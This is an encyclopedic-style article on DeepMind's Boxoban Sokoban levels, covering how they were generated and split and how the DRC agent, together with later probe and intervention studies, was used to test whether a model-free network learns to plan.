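# Boxoban: DeepMind's Sokoban levels and the study of learned planning

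## The Boxoban levels: rules, generation and difficulty sets (2017–2018)

Boxoban is a collection of about 1.5 million levels for the computer game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The AI company DeepMind released it in 2018. A program generated all the levels, and each is a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes and four targets. Researchers use them to study learned planning, meaning whether a neural network can learn to look ahead through training without being programmed to do so. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so an agent that only reacts to the current position tends to fail, and the large number of levels makes it hard to memorise solutions. The levels are also small enough for a conventional search program to solve, which gives researchers correct solutions to compare with a network's play.

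### The game

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban in 1981; the Japanese name means "warehouse keeper". The player sees the warehouse from above and walks one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player cannot push two boxes at once or pull a box. Any box may go on any target square.

The game is hard because the player cannot pull boxes. The level below, made up for illustration, uses Boxoban's text format, where `#` is a wall, `@` is the player, `$` is a box, `.` is a target and a space is empty floor.

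```
##########
#    #####
#$   #####
#@ $ . ###
#  $ . ###
#  $ . ###
#.     ###
#      ###
##########
##########
```

The player stands directly below a box. One step up gives this:

```
##########
#$   #####
#@   #####
#  $ . ###
#  $ . ###
#  $ . ###
#.     ###
#      ###
##########
##########
```

The box now sits in a corner. The player cannot push it down or right, because that would mean standing inside the wall above it or the wall on its left. The box can never move again, and since the corner is not a target, the level is lost, even though the other three boxes are still where they started. The player should have walked around the box, entered the corner and pushed the box down four squares to the target in the same column. Sokoban players call this kind of lost position a deadlock. Two boxes side by side against a wall can also make each other impossible to move, and some deadlocks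 become apparent only many moves after the mistake.

*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) proves that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to that class and a fast procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. Culberson constructed levels that imitate a Turing machine (the standard abstract computer) with a finite tape, so that a level has a solution exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input. A fast method for solving all Sokoban levels would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

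The theorem concerns boards of unlimited size, so it does not apply to Boxoban. The outer ring of every Boxoban level is wall, which leaves at most 64 squares. Four boxes and a player can be arranged on 64 squares in about 38 million ways, and interior walls reduce that number considerably, so a computer can search through the arrangements. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a study from the research organisation FAR AI, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran the classical search algorithm A* on the levels, and it took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor. Boxoban is interesting because a trained network has much less computation available before each move.

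### Learning with and without a model

The networks in these studies learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of them. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a set of probabilities over the possible moves given what it has observed.

A model-based agent has a model of its environment that predicts the results of actions, and it can consult those predictions before acting. A model-free agent has no such component and goes directly from observations to actions or to estimates of future reward. The distinction concerns what the designers build in and train for, so a model-free network could still work out future moves in its activations. That possibility later drew researchers to Boxoban.

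Researchers first used Sokoban to show that a learned model of the game could help an agent. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next frame of Sokoban. For each available action, their agent used this network to simulate five steps ahead, and another network learned to interpret the results. This agent solved 85% of levels. A standard model-free agent stayed below 60% after a billion steps of training, and an enlarged one reached 70%. To solve 87% of levels, the imagination-augmented agent needed about 1,400 simulated steps per level, while a strong tree-search program with a perfect model of the game needed about 25,000.

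Two years later, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used Sokoban in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* to argue that a general-purpose network could do without the built-in model. Weber and colleagues had generated a new level for every episode. Guez and colleagues wanted to limit the number of levels a network trained on and then test it on others, so they made a fixed collection, Boxoban.

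### How the generator makes a level

The levels come from the generator that Weber and colleagues had written for their own experiments. It works in three stages.

The level generator starts with a room made entirely of wall and carves out the floor by a random walk, always leaving the outer wall intact. The walk starts at a random square in a random direction, and at each step it picks a new random direction with probability 0.35. At each square it visits, the generator clears that square and some of its neighbours, using a pattern picked at random from a short list. The low chance of turning tends to produce long corridors, and the patterns make the space more convoluted. By default the walk lasts 1.5 times the sum of the room's width and height, which is 30 steps for a Boxoban room.

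Next the program picks random floor squares for the four targets and the player.

Then it plays the game backwards. It puts a box on every target, so that the level starts out solved, and lets the player walk or pull in each of the four directions. A pull run in reverse is a push, so any arrangement that the program reaches this way has a solution: the same moves in the opposite order. A depth-first search explores these arrangements, skipping repeats, down to a depth of 300 actions and up to a million positions. Each arrangement gets a score:

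$$\text{RoomScore} = \text{BoxSwaps} \times \sum_i \text{BoxDisplacement}_i$$

BoxSwaps counts how often the player left one box and began pulling another. BoxDisplacement is how far a box is from where it began, in rows plus columns. If the player switched boxes five times and the four boxes ended up 2, 3, 3 and 4 squares away, the score is 5 × 12 = 60. An arrangement with a box or the player on any target scores zero. The program returns the arrangement with the highest score. If none scores above zero, it tries again, with up to ten placements in each of up to ten rooms.

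The zero rule also excludes levels that could be solved by moving only one box. All four boxes must begin off target, so the reverse player must have pulled each of them at least once and switched boxes at least three times. Otherwise, the score is a rough guide to difficulty. It increases with distance and alternation along the path the search happened to take, but a depth-first search does not look for short paths, so a level with a high score may still have a quick solution. Weber and colleagues wrote that the heuristic does not guarantee complexity, but that in practice it gave a reasonable mix of difficulties.

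### Levels that a network failed

What the generator returns, minus repeats, is the unfiltered set. To get harder levels Guez and colleagues used trained agents as a sieve.

For the medium set, DeepMind trained a weaker agent and reset its memory at every time step, so it chose each move from the current image alone. It solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. DeepMind then generated new levels and kept only those the agent failed in all ten attempts. Since the agent failed about 5% of levels on a single try, the 500,000 medium levels must have taken roughly ten million draws or more. For the hard set, DeepMind trained a stronger agent on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, ran it on a separate batch of medium levels, and kept the first 3,332 that it failed ten times.

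A "hard" level in Boxoban is therefore one that a particular network failed to solve, which is different from one with a long solution, even if the two often go together. *Lost in the Grid* (2026), a test of language models that can read images, instead bases difficulty on the number of pulls. Its levels also come from pulling boxes backwards off their targets, but a breadth-first search records how many pulls each arrangement takes, and the starting arrangement must fall within a chosen range. Anyone can recompute that number, while recomputing Boxoban's difficulty requires the two agents.

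The filtering kept easy levels out of the medium and hard sets but did not remove difficult levels from the unfiltered set. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the easier sets occasionally contain hard levels. If the weaker agent failed about 5% of unfiltered levels on a single try, up to 45,000 of the 900,000 training levels could have qualified as medium. A network trained only on unfiltered levels has therefore encountered difficult ones, though infrequently.

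The medium levels are those that an agent with no memory between moves failed to solve, so they probably over-represent positions that need more computation than a small network can do at once. This makes them useful for testing whether extra thinking time helps, but a poor guide to how much it helps on ordinary levels. Comparisons between kinds of network on the hard set have a similar problem, because both filtering agents came from the family that Guez and colleagues were studying. A network with different weaknesses might solve some of those levels easily.

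### Files, splits and overlaps

The levels are plain text, in files of up to a thousand puzzles, with a semicolon and a number before each one. The format has no symbol for a box that already stands on a target, and it needs none, since the generator never returns such a level. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *An investigation of Model-free planning*, the public repository that holds the files, divide them as follows:

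| Set | Training | Validation | Test | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Levels as the generator returns them |
| Medium | 450,000 | 50,000 | none | Levels the weaker agent failed ten times |
| Hard | none | none | 3,332 in one undivided set | Medium levels the stronger agent failed ten times |

The repository and the 2019 paper name the splits differently. The paper's table of set sizes lists the 100,000 unfiltered levels and the 50,000 medium levels as "test" sets, but the repository calls them validation sets. The repository's unfiltered test set is a separate group of 1,000 levels from an earlier DeepMind paper on tree search. When Guez and colleagues report a score on "the test set", they could therefore mean either unfiltered group. Taufeeque and colleagues evaluated on the 1,000 levels to compare directly with the earlier scores, though those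 scores may come from the 100,000 levels instead. The ambiguity matters little, because all the unfiltered levels come from one source and a score near 99% on 1,000 levels is uncertain by only about half a percentage point.

A few levels occur in more than one set. Guez and colleagues report that the unfiltered and medium sets share 120 levels, but the overlap table in their paper is inconsistent. The table should be symmetric, yet it lists the overlap between unfiltered test and medium training as 10 levels in one cell and 1 in the mirrored cell, and another pair of cells has 1 and 0. The figure of 120 matches the row for medium training levels (119 plus 1). Even the highest reading of the table gives only 140 shared levels, out of half a million medium ones. Only the 10 medium evaluation levels that are also in the unfiltered training set could inflate a score, and they are 0.02% of the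 50,000 medium evaluation levels, too few to matter. The hard set shares no levels with the other sets.

### Rewards

Random play almost never solves a Sokoban level, so an agent that earned something only for a full solution would have next to nothing to learn from. Weber and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards along the way:

- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
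- +10 for solving the level
- −0.1 for every time step

The penalty for pushing a box off a target stops the agent from collecting points by repeatedly moving the same box on and off, and the penalty for each step encourages it to finish quickly. Episodes last at most 120 steps.

Guez and colleagues write that they follow this scheme, but they give the step penalty as 0.01. Taufeeque and colleagues, who set out to replicate their agent, use 0.1. A 30-step solution, the median length for the unfiltered training levels, earns 4 points for the four boxes and 10 for finishing if no box ever leaves a target. The total is 14 − 0.3 = 13.7 with a penalty of 0.01 per step and 14 − 3 = 11.0 with a penalty of 0.1. An agent that wanders for 120 steps and places no boxes on targets scores −1.2 with the smaller penalty and −12 with the larger. Total rewards from different papers are therefore comparable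 only if the step penalty was the same.

A misprint seems the most likely explanation, because Guez and colleagues say they adopted a scheme in which the cost is 0.1. Some other numbers in their paper were typographical errors, as Taufeeque and colleagues learned when they wrote to its authors about network sizes that did not match their own. The discount factor also encourages quick solutions. Both groups set it to 0.97, which shrinks a reward by 3% for every step of delay, so at the start of a 30-step solution the final 10 points count for about 4.1.

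### Later versions and uses

Other groups have repackaged the levels. Schrader's (2018) *gym-sokoban*, a widely used Python version of the game, includes a variant that loads them. MiniHack's *Boxoban* moves them into the dungeon game NetHack, with boulders for boxes and fountains for targets. It also changes the rewards to +1 for a solved level and 0.1 gained or lost per boulder, so its scores are not comparable with those above. InstaDeep's *boxoban-levels* stores every split as numerical arrays. One redistribution of DeepMind's *Boxoban Sokoban levels* leaves the puzzles unchanged but divides the hard set into 2,000 "seen" and 1,332 "heldout" levels. FAR AI wrote a faster version of the game in C++ and published the solutions its A* solver found.

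The levels were still in use in 2025 and 2026. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), an interpretability study, examines a network trained on the 900,000 unfiltered levels and tests it on medium and hard ones. *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) describes a stack of six policies that set subgoals for one another and solved 13% of unseen Boxoban puzzles without search, in 65 steps on average. Filenko (2026) compared heuristics for search programs on Boxoban and on levels by hobbyists. Recent tests of language models have tended to use their own, simpler levels. Those in *Lost in the Grid* have one to three boxes, and *SokoBench* (2026) uses only straight corridors, 5 to 100 squares long, with a single box.

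## The DRC agent and the behavioural evidence for planning (2019)

Guez and colleagues asked whether a neural network can learn to plan without built-in structure meant for planning. Earlier designs usually had such structure. The imagination-augmented agent (I2A) of Weber and colleagues contained a network that simulated the game. Other designs had no simulator, but their architecture imitated a known planning algorithm.

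Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, imitated value iteration, a classical method for working out how much future reward each state is worth. It starts from a rough guess and repeats the update

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the states are squares on a map, the update involves only a square and its neighbours. So does a convolution, the basic operation of image-processing networks, which computes a new value for every square from a small patch around it. A value iteration network therefore repeats a convolution and a maximum over actions a fixed number of times, and training fills in the rewards and transitions.

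In *TreeQN and ATreeC*, Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) built a network structured as a look-ahead tree. A learned function turns the network's description of the current state into one description for each possible action, and the network applies this function again to each result, down to a fixed depth. Other learned functions estimate rewards and values along the branches, and the network then combines these into an estimate for each immediate action. The ATreeC version outputs action probabilities.

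Both designs take their structure from planning, but their learning is model-free because they can learn from reward alone. Guez and colleagues removed the planning-based structure as well.

### What a planner should be able to do

Many definitions of planning require the agent to consider possible futures using an explicit model, which excludes any model-free agent. Guez and colleagues instead took what they call a behaviourist approach and tested for abilities that a planner should have. A planner should cope with layouts it has never seen, because it works out its answer on the spot. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the best move in every position. It should also do better with more time to think.

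### How the network works

The agent's network is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that carries a memory from one step to the next and controls it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid and convolutions compute the gates. DRC(D,N) is a stack of D ConvLSTM layers, each with its own weights, that runs N times for every move. Each run is called a tick.

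The agent receives the level as an image of 80 by 80 pixels. An encoder of two convolutional layers reduces it to a 10-by-10 grid with 32 numbers (channels) at each position, so each position corresponds to one square of the level. This encoding is written $i_t$, where $t$ counts moves. Every ConvLSTM layer receives it at every tick.

Layer $d$ at tick $n$ has a memory $c_d^n$ and an output $h_d^n$. It computes three gates, $F$ (forget), $I$ (input) and $O$ (output), and a candidate $G$ for what to write into memory:

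$$F = \sigma\big(W_F * i_t + U_F * h_{d-1}^{n} + V_F * h_d^{n-1} + b_F\big)$$

$$G = \tanh\big(W_G * i_t + U_G * h_{d-1}^{n} + V_G * h_d^{n-1} + b_G\big)$$

The formulas for $I$ and $O$ are the same as for $F$, with their own weights. The star is a convolution with a 3-by-3 patch, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each gate thus depends on the encoded image, the layer below and the layer's own previous output. The layer then updates its memory and produces its output, multiplying number by number:

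$$c_d^n = F \odot c_d^{n-1} + I \odot G, \qquad h_d^n = O \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

Suppose one number in the memory is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −1. Its new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3. With an output gate of 0.8, the layer outputs 0.8 × tanh(1.3), or about 0.69.

Let $s$ stand for all the memories and outputs in the stack and $f_\theta$ for one tick. For each move the network applies $f_\theta$ N times in a row, always to the same encoded image. With N = 3 this gives

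$$s_t = f_\theta\Big(f_\theta\big(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t),\; i_t\big),\; i_t\Big)$$

The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. Guez and colleagues call this the top-down connection. A 3-by-3 convolution moves information only one square at a time, so they also added a shortcut across the board called pool-and-inject. It takes the mean and the maximum of each channel over the whole grid, passes them through a linear layer and copies the result to every square at the next tick. An extra channel marks the edge of the board. These additions mattered little. Without pool-and-inject the network learned more slowly at first but ended at the same score, and without the top-down connection its scores varied more and ended slightly lower.

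After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded image and passes them through a layer of 256 units. It then outputs action probabilities (the policy) and an estimate of the discounted future reward (the value).

Training uses IMPALA, an actor-critic method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value output predicted, and less likely if it led to less. It also corrects the value estimates, but never trains the network to predict the next image.

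### From an image to a move

In the level drawn at the start of the previous section, a push upwards would trap a box in a corner. DRC(3,3) first encodes the image of this level into its 10-by-10 grid. In the first tick, layer 1 updates its memory from the grid, layer 2 from the grid and layer 1's output, and layer 3 from the grid and layer 2's output. The second tick starts again at layer 1, with the same image but with changed memories and layer 3's latest output. After the third tick, the signal has passed through nine layer updates in sequence, and the network outputs its probabilities. A good policy would put most of the probability here on moving right, the first step of the walk around the box.

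The agent's memories carry over from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished computation after the new image arrives. This could matter on a winding level, because nine 3-by-3 convolutions carry information at most nine squares. The corner in this example is two squares from the player, but tracing a long detour may take the ticks of several moves.

### Scores on unseen levels

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and its rivals on the 900,000 unfiltered training levels and tested them on levels outside that set.

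| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, 15-step simulations | Learned simulator | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) without a grid | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Look-ahead tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Value iteration | 12% | 56% |

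The CNN is a plain stack of convolutional layers. The ResNet is a deeper stack with connections that skip over layers, and neither network has a memory.

I2A had solved about 90% of levels in its original publication. Guez and colleagues attribute their lower figure to two differences in training. The original agent was given newly generated levels throughout training, so it could not overfit to a fixed set. Its simulator was also trained in advance, while theirs was trained alongside the agent.

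The table shows that planning structure is unnecessary for a high score, but it is weaker evidence that such structure is useless. ATreeC looked only two or three moves ahead and ran without the extra training on predicted rewards that Farquhar and colleagues had found helpful. The value iteration network suits Sokoban badly because it keeps its values on a map of squares, while the value of a Sokoban position depends on where all the boxes are. Its structure fits a simpler task, walking to a goal on a 32-by-32 map with obstacles. After a million steps, it solved 80% of these maps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3), although DRC(3,3) finished slightly ahead, at 99% to 97%.

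The ResNet is the more informative comparison. Guez and colleagues list it at 52.6 million parameters and DRC(3,3) at 2.0 million, but some of their counts were misprints, and Taufeeque and colleagues built versions with 3.1 and 1.3 million respectively. In their replication, DRC(3,3) reached 99.2% and the ResNet 95.4% after a billion steps, close to the original scores. The ResNet reached 97.9% after two billion. Both networks trained only on unfiltered levels, and the difference between them was much larger on medium levels, where DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%.

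Guez and colleagues also trained two DRC networks directly on medium levels. DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs one tick per move, scored 94%, and DRC(3,3) scored 91.5%. Both run nine layers in sequence for each move, but DRC(9,1) has separate weights for all nine. A high score therefore doesn't require repeating the same layers, though DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first. A single layer repeated nine times did worse than either on unfiltered levels. *Looped Actor* (2026) uses controlled comparisons on Boxoban to isolate what repeating layers adds to a policy.

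On the hard set, DRC(9,1) solved 80% of levels in under 48 minutes. For comparison, Guez and colleagues ran Levin tree search, an algorithm from *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) that explores move sequences using the real rules of the game, guided by a policy, in this case a DRC(1,1). The algorithm examines positions in increasing order of $d/\pi$, where $d$ is the number of moves from the start and $\pi$ is the probability that the policy assigns to that sequence of moves. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis show in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) that it examines at most $1 + d/\pi$ positions before reaching a given solution. For a 30-move solution, the limit is about 709 positions if the policy gives every move a probability of 0.9, and about 32 billion if it gives every move 0.5.

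The search solved 94% of the hard levels but took 10 hours. The trained network was much faster but could not solve many of the levels that the search solved.

### Fewer levels and more boxes

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on subsets of the unfiltered levels to test how much data the network needs. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) solved 6.5 percentage points fewer test levels than training levels, while DRC(1,1) solved 33.5 points fewer. One might expect the larger network to memorise more, but DRC(3,3) generalised better despite having about 300,000 more parameters. They also trained both networks to imitate an expert's moves. The two had similar errors on small training sets, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels.

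"Little data" here means few distinct levels, each of which the agents still played many times. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration: a small collection may contain too few easy levels to prepare the agent for harder ones.

They also took networks trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 percentage points and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. Weber and colleagues had reported a loss of 34 points for I2A, from 87% to 53%.

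### Extra time to think

In the last test, Guez and colleagues took networks fully trained on unfiltered levels and made them wait at the start of each medium level. For up to ten steps, they replaced the network's chosen action with a no-op, which does nothing. The image stayed the same while the network's memory kept changing, so each thinking step gave DRC(3,3) three more ticks. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 levels, and the DRC networks solved about 5% more of them. A plain LSTM, whose memory is a single list of numbers instead of a grid, did not improve.

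In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a similar gain on both medium and hard levels in a DRC(3,3) they trained themselves, so the effect is not limited to DeepMind's networks. The plain LSTM's failure is harder to interpret because such LSTMs played Sokoban much worse to begin with.

### Could heuristics produce the same results?

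The scores on unseen levels rule out memorised solutions, but the agent could still be relying on good general rules, such as never pushing a box into a corner that is not a target. The weaker of DeepMind's two filtering agents, a DRC(1,1) with one tick per move and no memory between moves, solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. Most of these levels evidently need little sequential computation, so a score of 99% is weaker evidence of planning than it first appears.

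The test with few levels is more demanding. Tamar and colleagues conceded that a reactive network could in principle learn the best policy for every task, given enough training data to cover them all. Ten thousand levels are far too few to cover Sokoban, so DRC(3,3) must have learned something that transfers. This could include local rules, since a convolution applies the same weights at every square and one level therefore provides many examples of boxes near walls. Weight sharing cannot be the full explanation, because DRC(1,1) also uses convolutions and overfitted badly. The additional layers and ticks clearly help, but the experiment changes both at once and cannot separate their effects.

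I think the thinking-time result is the best evidence for planning of the three, because a fixed mapping from image to action would produce the same action however much extra time it was given.

 It shows that the network continues to compute something useful while the image stays the same.

The agent could still be using a heuristic. For example, a network could store on each square an estimate of the distance to the nearest target, and correct each estimate from the neighbouring squares once per layer. Estimates far from any target would start out wrong and improve with every tick, so an agent that pushed boxes towards smaller numbers would solve more levels if it waited before moving. It would also cope with new layouts and learn from few examples, since the same correction applies everywhere. Yet it would never represent a sequence of its own future actions or compare one sequence with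 another. Some people would still call this planning, because value iteration also spreads values from square to square. The three tests cannot settle that disagreement, since both sides predict the same results. Bush and colleagues raise the same doubt when they ask whether the behaviour is "merely a result of complex learned heuristics". Later experiments on what the agent does with its extra time are also relevant.

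### Should behaviour define planning?

Guez and colleagues anticipated the objection that their agent only looks like a planner. They imagine a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly. A definition of planning that requires explicit look-ahead would exclude this network, even though it shows the same foresight as the process it emulates. They conclude that it is better to judge planning by an agent's interactions than by its inner workings. This also lets researchers compare agents with very different designs on equal terms.

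The thought experiment is persuasive for a near-perfect emulation, but DRC is not known to be one. A finite set of tests shows only how an agent behaves under the conditions tested, and two agents with equal scores may behave differently elsewhere if one searches and the other follows rules. The inference also has a gap, because an agent with the three abilities need not be a planner, even if every planner has them.

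Guez and colleagues also go beyond behaviour. In their abstract, they claim only that the agent has many of the characteristics of a planner, but in their discussion they suggest that the networks "learn an algorithm for approximate planning". A behavioural definition cannot support that claim about mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues object that the 2019 paper never made precise what it means for the network to plan internally.

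Bush and colleagues propose a definition between the two positions. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. It can make these predictions by any method, so it doesn't need an explicit model. However, checking whether an agent meets this definition requires looking at its activations, which Guez and colleagues had not done. Bush and colleagues therefore list DRC as only a "potential example" of a planning agent, based on the evidence available before their study.

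## Reading and changing the agent's plan, and why it paces (2024–2025)

Bush and colleagues define planning by what happens inside an agent, so testing their definition requires a trained network whose internals researchers can examine. DeepMind had released its levels but not its agents, so two groups trained their own.

FAR AI trained the first, a DRC(3,3) that solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 42.8% of the hard ones after 2 billion training steps. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) describes the replication. The study by Taufeeque and colleagues cited above is a longer version of that paper, revised in 2025.

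The replication was difficult. In another group's earlier attempt, the agent learned more slowly than the original and levelled off at a lower level of performance. FAR AI's DRC(3,3) and ResNet matched the learning curves from 2019, but its DRC(1,1) did not, and its training runs were less stable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also report in *Pacing Outside the Box* that, in preliminary runs, agents trained with PPO, another common method, solved far fewer levels than those trained with IMPALA.

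One of FAR AI's results complicates the case for memory. A ResNet and a DRC that score equally well on unfiltered levels also score about equally well on medium and hard ones. The DRC reaches higher scores on unfiltered levels too, so its large lead on harder levels may reflect greater overall skill rather than a particular advantage on difficult puzzles.

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, an eighth as long as FAR AI's agent, and it solves 97.3% of unfiltered test levels. It sees an 8-by-8 board without the outer wall, with a symbol on each square instead of coloured pixels. It loses only 0.01 reward per step and can stand still, so it has less reason to pace than FAR AI's agent.

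### What a probe measures

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some feature from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. In each DRC layer, the memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Call them $g$. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer $k$,

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$.

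For every square, Bush and colleagues asked in which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. In the corner-trap level drawn earlier, a good solution is to push the left-hand box down four squares. If the agent does this, the answer to the second question is "down" for the square where the box starts and the three below it, and "never" for the target. Because the correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, the researchers ran it for 3,000 episodes to collect training examples and for 1,000 more, on other levels, to test the probes.

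No box will leave about nine squares in ten, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 90% of the time and tell us nothing. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the probe's "left" answers are correct) with recall (how many of the true "left" squares it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

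If a probe predicts "left" for 10 squares and is correct on 8, and "left" is the correct label for 16 squares in all, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Averaging the F1 over the five labels gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

By this measure, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for the agent's steps, depending on the layer, and between 0.87 and 0.93 for box pushes. The same kind of probe, given the raw board, scored only 0.23 and 0.25, so the network must compute most of the prediction. Probes that were also given the eight neighbouring squares did much better on the raw board, at 0.46 and 0.52, but only slightly better on the network's memory, so the network apparently stores what will happen on a square at that square's position.

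The agent's plan, as the successful probes read it, seems closer to a map with arrows on it than to a list of moves by time. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these beat probes trained on the raw board by only a small margin. The arrows show the order of moves along a single route, but not which box goes first. FAR AI acknowledged this gap and trained further probes to predict the next box and the next target.

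FAR AI's own probe for box directions has an F1 of 86.4 out of 100, and it predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues got nearly the same F1, 84.5, with a probe that reads all the layers of their ResNet together. The ResNet has no memory, so it works out its future moves afresh from every image, layer by layer. Being able to read a plan from a network is therefore not evidence that the network is recurrent. Because the DRC has memory, it can also continue working on its plan at the next step.

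A high F1 also does not show that the network uses the information. A layer can contain a good forecast that no later layer uses, and the forecast may only correlate with whatever selects the move. Researchers who study planning in language models face the same problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trains probes to predict which animal a model will mention in the next sentence of a story, but counts a feature as planning only if it has a causal effect on the planned word.

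### From prediction to intervention

To address this problem, Bush and colleagues first probed for the two kinds of arrow, then watched how the arrows changed while the agent played. Finally, they altered the arrows to see whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

The second stage produced pictures in which arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way, and a few ticks later showed it taking a longer route. In other levels, the arrows led from two boxes to the same target before one route switched to another target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows only sometimes changed.

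These are hand-built levels, chosen because the arrows are easy to follow, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it. FAR AI reports a medium training level on which its agent never resolves a conflict of this kind. The agent repeatedly puts one box on a target, pushes it off and puts another there. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say such failures are rare.

When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, the arrows matched its later moves better and better over the 15 extra ticks. In another test, the agent could push a box next to it straight onto a target, but this would seal off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. With the shortest corridors, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. At the three greater lengths, it needed one, two and three thinking steps to solve at least half. Information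 about the far end evidently takes time to reach the entrance. The distance heuristic described earlier would show the same delay, so the corridor test is stronger evidence of step-by-step computation than of planning.

For the third stage, the researchers added a probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the memory at the chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + \alpha\, w_k$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and was 1 in the main experiment. They used 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They wrote "never" along the short route at every step, and wrote the appropriate direction on the first square of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by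 the long route.

| Layer | Agent takes the long path | Same, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between draws. Almost any disturbance along the short route may be enough to turn the agent away from it. Trained weights still succeeded far more often, especially in the third layer, and the arrows elsewhere on the board changed to fit the new route.

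A different set of 200 levels gives better evidence, because there the intervention makes the agent play better instead of worse, which is hard to explain as an effect of scrambling its memory. The agent solves most of these levels if it waits before moving, but if it moves at once it fails all of them, because it pushes a box into the mouth of a corridor it still needs. Bush and colleagues wrote into the agent's memory the arrow it would have arrived at by waiting, such as a step into the corridor. With suitable intervention strengths and layers, the agent then solved levels it otherwise failed.

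They also found that the arrows became readable early in training, during the same period that the agent began to benefit from thinking steps. This timing is weaker evidence, because many things improve at once early in training.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. The agents had no web access and were not given the 2025 results. On average, they recovered 75.8% of eleven findings. They did best on the probes and worse on the interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. The underlying models may have been trained on the 2025 paper, but rival systems built on the same models recovered less than 20%, so recall alone probably doesn't explain the result.

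### How much control the probes give

FAR AI tested its probes on ordinary play instead of special levels. The researchers used each probe's weights to push the network, at a given step, towards a different move from the one it was about to make. This worked 49.3% of the time on average and 82.5% in the best case with the box-direction probe, compared with 7.1% and 20.7% with the agent-direction probe.

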